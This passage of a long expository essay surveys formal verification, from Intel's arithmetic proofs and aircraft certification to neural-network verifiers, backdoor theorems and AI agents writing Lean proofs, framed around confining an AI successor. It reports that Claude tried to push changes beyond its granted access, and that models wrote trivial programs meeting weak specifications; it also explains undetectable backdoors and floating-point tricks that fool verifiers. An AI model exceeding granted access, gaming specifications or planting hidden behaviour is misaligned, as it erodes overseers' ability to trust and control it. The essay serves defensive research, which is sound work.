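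Like any test, this trial shows only that these attackers failed in the time they had. But it did test whether the assumptions about the hardware and the set-up held on a real vehicle, which the proof does not cover. The engineers had not verified, and did not need to verify, the software that the red team controlled at the start. Like the Airlock, this design could confine an unverified AI agent, as long as the agent could cause the feared harm only by getting through the kernel's barriers.

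### How Intel stopped testing one part of a processor

In 1994 a fault in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor became public, and the company began to invest heavily in proofs about arithmetic. For years these proofs supplemented simulation. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) reports that Intel used proof as the main method of validating the Core i7's execution cluster, the part that carries out all the processor's calculations and implements more than 2,700 different operations.

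Their technique, symbolic simulation, feeds variables through a model of the circuit. For a circuit that adds two bits, an ordinary simulation might use the inputs 1 and 0. A symbolic simulation uses a and b, and produces the expressions "a or b, but not both" for the sum and "a and b" for the carry. The engineer compares these expressions with the specification, and a single run covers all four possible inputs. Two 80-bit numbers have 2^160 possible combinations, far too many to try, but symbolic simulation can handle most of the cluster's operations directly. Engineers have to split harder ones, such as division, into steps.

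The project took about twenty person-years, with a team about as large as one that would have tested the cluster, or slightly larger. The team entirely dropped coverage-driven testing, the main method elsewhere on the chip, in which engineers list all the interesting situations they can think of and run random inputs until each has occurred. Engineers still used simulation to try out the basic functions before proofs were ready, and they continued to simulate the whole chip. During the whole-chip simulations, a program checked every assumption that the proofs made about the rest of the processor, which led the team to correct many of those assumptions.

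Three bugs in the cluster escaped and reached the first silicon chips:

- The specification of one operation was incomplete and left open when it should signal a special event.
- The team had not yet verified the logic that confused two simultaneous messages.
- The cluster correctly followed an agreed protocol with the memory unit, but the protocol itself gave the wrong result.

None of the escaped bugs violated a property that the team had proved. The execution engine had fewer escaped bugs than any other cluster, although the clusters do different work and arithmetic is especially well suited to formal proof. Intel kept the practice, and by 2021, according to Bar Kama and Kaivola, comprehensive proof of the execution engine had been standard in virtually all Core projects for two decades.

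The replacement was possible because Intel had a reference model that defined the right result of nearly every operation, and because the cluster had a clear boundary where full-chip simulation could check the assumptions. Intel also had a strong reason to look for something better than simulation. The full-chip model ran at two or three cycles a second, compared with 2.66 billion for the finished processor, so all the simulation before production amounted to only a few minutes of real operation.

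### Proof in place of tests for aircraft

Regulators as well as manufacturers have accepted proofs in place of tests. Developers of aircraft software usually follow DO-178C, a standard from 2011. Its supplement DO-333 allows them to use formal analysis for some of the evidence that would otherwise come from tests. The main tests it can replace are unit tests, which check each small piece of code against its detailed requirements. To replace tests this way, a developer must use a sound method and justify every assumption. If the proof is about the source code, the developer must also show that the result holds for the machine code.

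When developers measure which lines of code their tests have run, they also discover lines that no requirement calls for. Proofs don't reveal such lines, so a developer who replaces tests with proofs must find another way to show that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended code or data flows. Such a check should catch omissions like IronFleet's missing requirement.

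Some tests must still run on the target computer, the type that will fly. These tests check whether the software and hardware work together, for instance whether interrupts arrive as expected, whether tasks finish in time and how the software responds to a hardware fault. DO-333 still requires tests in roughly the same areas where seL4's assumptions failed.

Airbus had started using formal proof before the supplement existed. For some of the most critical software on the A380, it replaced unit tests with unit proof. Engineers wrote preconditions and postconditions for each C function, and a tool named Caveat tried to prove that the function met them. Airbus also used Astrée, which automatically checks for run-time errors such as division by zero or an index outside an array. In 2003 Astrée proved that the A340's primary flight-control program, with 132,000 lines of C, contained no such errors.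 This proof covers far more code than seL4's but establishes much less about it, because a program without run-time errors can still steer the aircraft the wrong way. Airbus continued to test the integrated software on its target computers.

Components that learn from data do not fit these rules well. Under DO-178C, developers are supposed to trace each piece of code to a requirement, but nobody can trace an individual weight of a neural network to one. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance that calls for "learning assurance", which is evidence about the training data, the training process and the trained model. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and models that stop learning before they enter service. Formal methods are one way to check how stable the trained model is. In 2023 EASA and Collins Aerospace tried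 this on a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last.

The US Federal Aviation Administration made a similar distinction in its 2024 roadmap between "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, and "learning" AI, which continues to change. It proposed to begin with the fixed kind and with low-risk uses. An AI system that modifies itself in operation would therefore have to wait for rules that did not yet exist.

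### Two old objections

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program proofs could never earn the trust that mathematicians place in theorems. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to others, simplify it and use it in their own work. De Millo and colleagues expected nobody to do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull. They also doubted that the method would scale to real software, and saw no reason why verifying a modified program should be easier than verifying the original.

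The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied that a general election should not decide whether a theorem follows from its axioms. Proof checkers were a more practical answer, because they can check a formal proof without human readers.

De Millo and colleagues were right that few people would read such proofs, which can run to 480,000 lines of Isabelle. But the lack of readers has not led to known faults in the verified code of seL4, and the prediction about scale failed for both seL4 and CompCert. Lipton's own blog later reported CompCert's success, in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019). Verifying a modified kernel also took less effort than starting again, and even the reply permission took only 17% of the original effort. De Millo and colleagues' account of trust fits specifications much better, because no checker can determine whether a specification expresses what people want.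 Outsiders found a gap in IronFleet's specification by reading it, arguing about it and trying it on a counter.

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can establish facts about an algorithm, which is abstract, but that a program running on a machine is a physical process and only experience can show how it will behave. Ten computer scientists signed an angry letter to the journal, complaining that Fetzer had misrepresented their field and that nobody in it claimed absolute certainty about physical machines. The logician Jon Barwise compared program proofs with other applied mathematics. An engineer's calculation for a bridge is also about a model, and it is useful as long as nobody mistakes the model for the bridge.

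Fetzer's central point has held up. In both the stray interrupts on the seL4 board and the Meltdown attack, hardware did something that a model left out. But the proofs still add a good deal. CompCert relied on the same physical machine as the other compilers, and its proof still removed a whole class of faults that the others had.

### Where the faults were, and which systems are missing

In these cases, the properties that people had proved held up, and testers found the faults in unverified code, in specifications, in the tools around the prover and in assumptions about hardware. A developer who receives a certified program would therefore do well to focus testing on these areas. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests on this principle that, without testing the verified code, could detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. One of the tests deliberately damages a program and checks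 whether it still passes verification. If it does, the specification is probably missing something.

The record is much weaker evidence about how often verification succeeds, because failed projects leave no verified software behind. Klein and colleagues mention several failed projects. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, spent five person-years on a secure version of Unix in the 1970s and finished 20% of the proofs about its code. A later project set out to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V, which lets several operating systems share one machine, but settled for a small idealised version. seL4's developers designed their kernel to be easy to verify from the start.

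All the successes also concern systems whose correct behaviour somebody could write down. The definition of a programming language specifies what its compiler should do, and a reference model did the same for Intel's arithmetic. The software that starts an AI successor, stores its weights or restricts its network access resembles these cases, so their record is a reasonable guide to what a certificate for that software would be worth. The record gives no comparable rate for the successor's weights, because none of these projects tried to prove anything about a large trained network.

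## Neural networks: hardness theorems and measured results

Researchers have tried to prove properties of trained weights too, though for networks far smaller than a language model. Most of this work concerns ReLU networks. Each hidden unit in such a network computes a weighted sum z of the numbers it receives, adds a constant, and outputs

ReLU(z) = z if z > 0, and 0 otherwise.

The last layer computes weighted sums without this rule. A specification consists of a region of inputs and a region of outputs, and the network satisfies it if every input in the first region leads to an output in the second. For example, the inputs might be all images that differ from one photograph by at most one brightness level per pixel, and the outputs those in which "pedestrian" has the highest score. Rice's theorem does not rule out checking this, because a single forward pass always ends, but the check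 can take far too long.

### Why the question is hard

A unit is on if its sum is positive, in which case it passes the sum along unchanged. Otherwise it is off and contributes nothing. If we knew which units were on, the network would reduce to a linear function, and computers can quickly find the largest value of a linear function under linear constraints. But many units are on for some inputs in the region and off for others, and n of these undecided units give up to 2^n combinations. For 300 units, that is up to about 2 × 10^90.

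A cleverer method might avoid most of these combinations, but probably no method does so for every network. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A counterexample is an input in the region whose output falls outside the permitted region. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, since a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

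The proof turns logical puzzles into networks. A puzzle of the type called 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and a solution makes every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The unit

ReLU(b − a − c)

outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. An input such as a = 0.5 would be cheating, so the network also computes

ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1)

for each variable, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Adding everything up gives a total that is zero exactly when the input solves the puzzle. The property "the total is always positive" is therefore true exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and a verifier that was fast and right for every network would solve every puzzle.

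This result concerns the worst case. Comparing a circuit with its specification is just as hard in the worst case, and Intel does it routinely. But the theorem does suggest that some true properties of networks probably have no short proof. When a property is false, a counterexample is a short proof that it fails, since anyone can run the network on it. If every true property also had a short, easily checked proof, then NP and co-NP, two classes of problems that most researchers believe to be different, would be equal.

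### A network with two hidden units

Take a network whose inputs x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 + h2

Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 3. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound for each quantity in the network. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, and the method proves only that y is at most 4. It is sound, but like the eBPF verifier it does not track how the quantities are related. Here h1 and h2 cannot both reach 2, because h1 reaches 2 only when x2 is 1 and h2 only when x2 is −1.

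Splitting on the units recovers this information:

| h1 | h2 | y | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2·x1 | 2 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| off | on | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 2, which the network reaches at x1 = x2 = 1, so the property holds.

A method called branch and bound makes only the splits it needs. Suppose it begins with h1. If h1 is off, then y = h2, and the interval bound of 2 is enough without splitting on h2. If h1 is on, the bound is still 4, so the method also splits on h2, which makes three cases instead of four. In a large network it skips many more cases, because settling a case early removes every combination below it.

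Better bounds also reduce the number of splits. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never rises above the line z/2 + 1. Therefore

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

This time x2 cancels out, and the proof needs no splits. The method is called linear bound propagation because it carries linear expressions through the network instead of plain numbers. It still over-approximates the network, so it can't prove that y is at most 2.5 without splitting.

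Loose bounds get worse with depth. Suppose each layer replaces two numbers a and b with a + b and a − b. Two such layers double the original numbers, so their ranges become twice as wide, but interval arithmetic makes them four times as wide. After twenty layers, the interval bound is 1,024 times too wide. Linear expressions avoid this error but introduce a new one at every undecided ReLU.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the most successful tools now combine linear bounds, branch and bound, and graphics processors. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes of the lines it uses as lower bounds on ReLU, step by step, to tighten its overall bounds. It can do this because any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU. It also includes the condition behind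 each split, such as x1 + x2 ≤ 0, when it calculates the bounds.

A finished search could serve as a certificate. For the small network, the certificate would list the three cases with a short calculation for each, and a checker would confirm that the cases cover every input and the calculations are right. Kaulen and colleagues describe such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Until tools have to supply them, anyone who relies on a verdict must trust the whole tool.

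### ACAS Xu, then and now

The standard early test was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had computed a table of advice of more than two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network has 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights. It receives five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, such as a strong left turn. One property requires that the network never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

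The early tests covered 186 combinations of a network and a property. Kaulen and colleagues report that the original verification took from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools decided every case within the 116-second limit, proving that the property held in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

### Results from the 2025 competition

VNN-COMP, held every year since 2020, compares verification tools on the same problems and on computers of equal cost. In 2025, seven tools completed it. Tools earned 10 points for a correct verdict and lost 150 for a wrong one. Each group of properties had a total time limit of six hours. The table gives some of the winner's results.

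| Network | Weights | Property | Limit for each property | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for variants of a sentence | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Safety functions for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | The controlled system stays safe | not stated | 12 of 12 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label for a slightly altered image | 100 s | 125 of 200 |
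| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label for a slightly altered image | 100 s | 129 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one and all pixels | not stated | 18 of 18 |

In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN decided 2,575 of 2,699 cases, or 95%. Without the tiny sentence classifiers, it decided 92%. Neither figure estimates how often verification would succeed on networks in ordinary use, because the people who proposed the problems also selected the cases. For the 100-class image networks, for example, they made the task harder by removing images that a basic method could handle. They could also choose networks and regions that suited the tools.

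The number of weights also predicts difficulty poorly. One group included networks with up to 67 million weights but only two inputs, so a tool could divide the input region into small pieces. This is much harder for a small colour image with 3,072 input values. The vision transformers have fewer than a thousandth as many weights as VGG-16, yet the winning tool left 75 of their 200 cases undecided.

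Some tools also gave wrong answers. One group consisted of 50 properties in which the designers had hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found all 50, though its own team had proposed this group. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 of these false properties as true, and CORA, which came fourth, did so for 18. The official scoring gave points for these errors. Kaulen and colleagues plan to explore scoring against the known answers. The tools made these errors although they are based on sound methods, which is why a certificate from an independent checker would be worth having.

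The competition also allows a direct comparison of proof with sampling. A tool called SobolBox spreads test points evenly through the region, improves the most promising ones by local search, and reports a property as true if it finds no violation. The competition credited it with reporting 795 of the sentence classifiers' properties as true. But α,β-CROWN proved only 433 and found counterexamples to the other 647, so at least 362 of SobolBox's 795 reports were wrong, even though these networks have just 30 inputs. Better searches missed fewer violations, with four other tools finding at least 636 of the 647 counterexamples.

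Results from the following year are harder to interpret. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists properties of vision transformers on which one tool reached a verdict in about a second while most others gave no answer. This would be a large advance if the verdicts were proofs. But the 2025 competition admitted sampling tools, whose verdicts can be fast and wrong, so speed alone does not show that these verdicts are proofs.

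### Proofs about small neighbourhoods

Most of the image properties cover small changes to one picture. In the vision-transformer tests, every colour value may change by up to 1/255, which is one brightness level. For an image with 3,072 such values, this allows about 10^1466 variants, far too many to test. But there are about 10^7398 possible images of that size, and a slightly brighter or rotated version of the picture usually lies outside the proved region. Another group of tests covers camera movements in a room, and Kaulen and colleagues give a hundredth of a millimetre as an example distance.

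A developer cannot cover all realistic inputs by adding up such proofs, since even a billion neighbourhoods would make up a negligible part of the space, and there is no list of the images a system will receive. A proof for each test image makes a test more informative, but extending the results to new images still relies on statistics.

Wider regions are practical to verify when a network has only a few inputs with a physical meaning. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole ranges of flight situations. The safety functions for controllers have two to six inputs, such as positions and speeds, and their properties must hold throughout a bounded set of states. The winner proved six of these twelve properties and refuted the other six. These results also depend on a world model, in this case a formula for how the controlled system moves.

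Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but Dolcetti and colleagues cite evidence that such training can drastically reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. The competition's vision transformers, which their designers kept very small and trained to resist small changes, label only 60% and 62% of the test images correctly. Ordinary networks exceed 90% on the same ten-class set.

### Transformers and language models

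Transformers are difficult for these methods because of attention, the operation that determines how much each part of the input influences the others. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, then applies exponentials and a division, and none of these operations splits into an "on" and an "off" case. Bounds on products can also be loose. If u lies between −1 and 1, then u × u lies between 0 and 1, but a method that treats the factors as unrelated gives a range from −1 to 1.

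The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and three attention heads, and their designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler one. A language model with 200 billion weights is more than two million times as large as either. Dolcetti and colleagues see a general problem in the field, which mostly studies simple architectures and has few publications on transformers.

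The sentence classifiers show how one can verify part of a language system. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other handles medical questions. A larger model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers write variants of a sentence, for instance with typing errors or different wording, and find the smallest box that contains the resulting lists. The verifier proves that the small classifier gives the same verdict everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the larger model, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

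Other work on language models avoids analysing the weights. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) considers an attacker who adds up to d tokens to the end of a harmful request to get it past a filter. The paper's method runs the filter on the full text and on every version with between 1 and d tokens removed from the end, and rejects the request if the filter objects to any of them. One of these versions is the original request, so if the filter recognises the original as harmful, the method will reject it with any added ending of up to d tokens. This theorem holds for any filter that always gives the same answer for the same text. But it does not establish that the filter recognises harmful requests in the first place, and the extra checks can cause more false alarms.

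A "certificate" can also be statistical. *Quantitative Certification of Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (2024), by Isha Chaudhary and colleagues, defines a distribution of questions, samples from it, and computes bounds on the probability that a model answers correctly. The bounds hold with high confidence for questions from that distribution. They are a careful version of the 3/n rule and depend on the same conditions, so they do not replace testing.

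A faster verifier would not be enough for a language model either, because nobody has formally defined which outputs are harmful.

### Proofs based on how a network works

General verifiers treat a network's weights as arbitrary numbers. A proof could be much shorter if it used an explanation of how the network does its task. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find such an explanation by working out what algorithm the weights implement. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues tested whether these explanations make proofs shorter.

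Their networks were small transformers trained to do the same job as `largest`. In the main experiment, the list had four entries, each with 64 possible values. Running the network on all 64^4 lists, about 17 million, gives its exact accuracy. The shorter proofs use the fact that the network attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. One can measure how much more the network attends to one number than another, for every pair or triple of values, and bound the effect of everything else. This proves a theorem such as "the network is right on at least 90% of all lists" with far fewer calculations.

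Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks that differed in their random starting weights. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was noise in the trained weights, which deviate slightly from the algorithm they approximately implement, without any pattern that a proof could use. These deviations largely cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst case at each step, and the allowances add up until the bound is too loose to be informative.

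In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the approach to networks that had learned another task, combining two rearrangements of five objects into one. The proof ran about three times as fast as trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier papers gave no useful bound on accuracy. This suggests that such proofs can also serve as a strict test of whether an explanation of a network is right.

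These theorems give someone approving a successor less assurance than the proof for `largest`, which covers every list. A guarantee of 99% accuracy allows errors on about 168,000 of the 17 million lists, possibly including one that an attacker chose in advance. Nobody has produced a comparable proof for a large language model.

### Real numbers and machine numbers

The arithmetic in the example with two hidden units was exact, but computers round. A common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, so 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216. The order of operations then affects the result:

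(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in an order that can vary with the chip, the software and the number of requests they handle together. The same weights can therefore define slightly different functions on different machines.

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on one computer and satisfied it on another, which had not come up in earlier competitions. They calculated the results twice, strictly and with a tolerance of one millionth, and two places in the ranking changed.

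Rounding can also make a proof misleading. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) by finding misclassified images within regions that a verifier had declared safe. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, published the same year, Dániel Zombori and colleagues built a network that caused errors in a verifier designed to give exact answers.

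Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up ensures that the interval contains the exact result, but Attila Szász and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the interval can still exclude the machine's output. The second calculation above needs no rounding and gives an interval containing only 1, the exact answer, but a machine that adds in the first order outputs 0. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently depending on the order and precision of the arithmetic, and none of the verifiers they tested detected this.

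For an honestly trained network this gap is usually tiny, and a safety margin can cover it if someone proves a bound on the rounding error. The gap is more serious when an untrusted system supplies the weights, because that system could look for weights that exploit it. The developer would then need a proof about the arithmetic the deployed machine actually performs. Using whole-number arithmetic would make the order of additions irrelevant as long as no sum overflows. But Thomas Henzinger and colleagues proved in 2021 that exact verification of such networks is PSPACE-hard, and therefore at least as hard as every problem in NP and probably harder.

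### Behaviour that the trainer has hidden

The fault in the version of `largest` that fails on one secret number is visible in the code. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a neural network can contain such a fault, called a backdoor, that no efficient examination of its weights will reveal. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone with secret knowledge can trigger. An examination is efficient if its computing time grows only moderately with the size of the problem, so the theorem does not cover an examiner with unlimited time.

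The result has two versions with different assumptions:

- If the examiner can only run the model, the theorem applies to any classifier. The examiner cannot find even one input on which the altered and the original model differ, provided that standard cryptography is secure.
- If the examiner can also read the weights and the training data, the theorem covers certain simple training methods, including one for networks with a single hidden layer. It assumes that particular mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice.

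Suppose a backdoor lets the trainer change a model's answer by slightly altering almost any input. Backdoored models are then not robust, so a sound robustness verifier must reject them. If the verifier is also efficient, it must reject nearly all honestly trained models from the same training method too. Otherwise its verdicts could be used to tell the two kinds apart, which the theorem rules out. Goldwasser and colleagues regard this as a significant theoretical obstacle to certifying robustness.

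The verifier in this argument sees only the model. A trainer could also supply a proof of robustness, and no valid proof can exist for a model that is not robust. But an honest trainer could not find the proof efficiently from the finished weights alone, since the verifier could then do the same. The trainer would need to use knowledge gained during training, or choose from the start a kind of network that is easy to verify.

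Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss proofs that the trainer correctly followed an agreed training procedure. These proofs help only if the trainer cannot choose the random numbers used in training. The developer could supply those numbers, or several parties could generate them together. Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor, because a backdoor can be built to survive it.

Later defences try to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer and colleagues, 2024) does this for tasks whose right answers have a simple mathematical structure. Suppose the right answer f(x) is a weighted sum of the inputs. Instead of running the model on x, the user picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. If the range of r is wide enough, neither input reveals x, so an attacker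 who chose x has almost no chance of triggering the backdoor. The method does not carry over to writing code or answering questions in ordinary language, because nobody knows of a similar structure for those tasks.

Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a different defence in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*. In their model, the attacker must be able to plant a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger, and the defender tries to recognise the trigger when it arrives. They prove that an efficient defence exists for every class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. Under a cryptographic assumption, they also prove that none exists for programs in general.

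These theorems mean that if an AI system trains its successor, the developer cannot in general rule out hidden behaviour by testing the successor and inspecting its weights. They do not show that ordinary training produces such behaviour by accident, or that any current AI system has planted it. The version for examiners who can read the weights also does not cover the training of today's large transformers.

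The developer can reduce the risk by verifying the training program and requiring a cryptographic proof that this program produced the weights from agreed data and from random numbers that the developer supplied. Generating such a proof for a large model still takes a great deal of computation. The Airlock's guarantee does not depend on the weights, so it holds even if the successor contains a backdoor.

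## Experiments in which AI writes the code and the proof

Much of the software around an AI successor is ordinary code, such as the program that loads its weights or a gate like the Airlock. People know how to verify such code, but it takes a lot of work. Proving seL4's C code correct took 20.5 person-years. AI systems could save people much of this work by writing the proofs. Nobody would have to trust the AI systems, provided that the specification is right and the proof checker accepts only valid proofs. In experiments since 2025, AI systems have rapidly improved at writing proofs. The experiments have also exposed many faulty specifications and, in 2026, a series of faults in the checkers.

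### Scores on small programs

Producing verified code involves three tasks: writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) scored each task separately on 189 small programming problems in Lean. Half of the reference solutions have nine lines or fewer. OpenAI's o3, the best general-purpose model tested, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the problems and a correct specification for 52.3%, but it found a proof for only 4.9% in one attempt. Goedel Prover V2, a model specialised in theorem proving, reached 11.2%. Sixty-four rounds of correction using Lean's error messages raised the rate to 20.1%.

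The choice of language makes a large difference. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications in three languages. "Vericoding" is their word for having a model write code and a proof from a formal specification. They gave nine models five attempts at most of the tasks, with these results:

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
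|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver fills in the routine steps, and the model only needs to supply hints such as loop invariants. Verus is harder than Dafny because its programs use machine integers, so the proofs must deal with overflow. In Lean, the model writes the proof itself. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models do worse in Lean mainly because their Lean training data was mostly mathematics.

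On an older set of 782 Dafny programs, where the code already exists and the model only adds the hints, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025.

The 2025 scores for Lean are now badly out of date. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated CLEVER, a Lean benchmark of 161 problems. For each problem, the model reads an English description, writes a specification and proves it equivalent to a human-written reference specification. It then writes the code and proves that the code meets the reference. In the original evaluation, the best methods completed all of these steps for one problem.

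Sosso and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 as agents that could run Lean, search its library and revise their work. The best agent completed 59 problems. Most of the remaining failures were due to errors in the reference specifications, about half of which were wrong. On problems with sound premises, the three agents' success rates ranged from 75.2% to 96.2%.

Bursuc and colleagues had tested nine models on the same 161 problems, with the reference specification supplied, and together the models solved 13. Less than a year later, the agents proved their code correct against 67.9% to 92.3% of the sound reference specifications. The comparison is rough because the earlier models had five attempts and no tools, and it does not separate the effect of better models from that of better tools.

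Sosso and colleagues conclude that CLEVER is no longer hard enough, and several newer benchmarks set harder tasks. *VeriContest* (2026) takes problems from programming competitions and requires verified Rust code. NTP4VC uses verification conditions from existing verification projects. Dalek Bench, one of the two main tests in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), requires a model to complete or repair proofs inside an existing Lean repository. *Vero* (2026) tests whether agents can build whole verified repositories.

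The main reason to be cautious about the high scores is that the tasks are small. Most tasks in the vericoding set have solutions under 100 lines, and Bursuc and colleagues found that longer solutions failed more often. Changes to seL4 took a lot of work when they broke invariants elsewhere in the kernel, which can't happen when the whole program is a single function.

### Larger projects

Some projects have gone well beyond single functions. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, had agents develop a small programming language, Radix, in about 7,400 lines of Lean. In *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, de Moura reports that the agents proved that Radix programs are memory-safe and that its interpreter is correct, and that he did not edit a single line. Claude also tried to push changes to Lean's own repository, but failed because de Moura had given it access only to Radix. Any system whose proofs are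 being checked should likewise be unable to change the proof checker.

*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents working in parallel ported the verified C compiler CompCert to Lean in six weeks. CompCert is far larger than any program in the benchmarks, but the agents could start from a design, a specification and a proof that people had spent years on.

Lean Squad, a tool from GitHub's research group, studies an existing codebase, writes specifications for it and proves theorems in Lean, with almost no human work. On three real codebases, *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems and real bugs in the software that flies a drone. The bugs are the firmer result, because anyone can confirm a bug by running the program. The number of theorems alone is little evidence that the code is correct, because a tool that infers what a program should do from its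 code may turn a mistake into a requirement and then prove that the program meets it. And unless the code is itself in Lean, the theorems are about a Lean model of the code, which may differ from the original.

### lean-zip: 106 million runs against a verified library

The most informative test of AI-written proofs so far concerns lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved it correct without human help. In simplified notation, one of the main theorems is

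decompress(compress(data)) = data, for all data smaller than one gigabyte.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when an outsider attacked the library with the help of Claude. The blog's author first removed the theorems, specifications and documentation from a copy of the code, so that Claude would not learn of the proofs and give up early. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. A fuzzer runs a program again and again on automatically varied inputs and records any crash. Claude also used tools that detect memory faults which do not cause a crash, and wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against zlib. The fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times.

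The fuzzers found no memory fault in the verified code. By the 3/n rule, this would bound the rate of such faults at about three in a hundred million, but only for inputs chosen the way the fuzzers chose them. The result is evidence of memory safety, not of the theorem above, which is not about memory. Claude, still unaware that the code was verified, attributed its safety to Lean's type system. The tools looked for crashes and memory faults, so they could have missed a decompressor that quietly returned the wrong data, an error that only the theorem rules out.

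One memory fault did turn up in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. If n is close to 2^64, the sum wraps round to a small number, and the program writes far more data than the reserved space can hold. The subtracting version of `largest` has the same kind of error. The fault was present in every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, and no proof about lean-zip could have revealed it, because those proofs assume that the runtime is correct.

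The remaining fault was in lean-zip itself, in the module that reads ZIP archives. The module tried to reserve as much memory as the archive's declared size, so a 156-byte file that declared several exabytes of data could crash the program. The ordinary `unzip` program first checks the declared size against the size of the file. The agents had not proved anything about this module. The bugs that Csmith found in CompCert were also mostly in parts that had not been verified.

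The round-trip theorem would not have ruled out this crash even if it had covered the archive module, because it applies only to data that lean-zip itself has compressed, and an attacker supplies a file that no normal compressor would produce. The theorem also does not require the compressed data to be smaller or to be in a format that other programs can read, so two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. lean-zip has further theorems about the compression format, but a reader who saw only the round-trip theorem could easily expect more than it guarantees. The one-gigabyte limit, by contrast, is stated openly, and Lean's slides of June 2026 show a later version of the theorem in which the caller sets the limit.

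### Proofs of the wrong statement

Bursuc and colleagues found that when a Dafny specification was weak, models wrote a trivial program that satisfied it as written.

One of VERINA's problems shows how a specification can be too weak. The function takes a list and a position k, counted from zero, and must return the list without the element at k. The specification requires that the result be one element shorter, that the elements before k stay the same, and that the later elements each move one place earlier. If the list is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and k is 2, the right answer is 1, 2, 4, 5. But if the author forgets the last requirement, a program that returns 1, 2, 4, 4 can also be proved to meet the specification.

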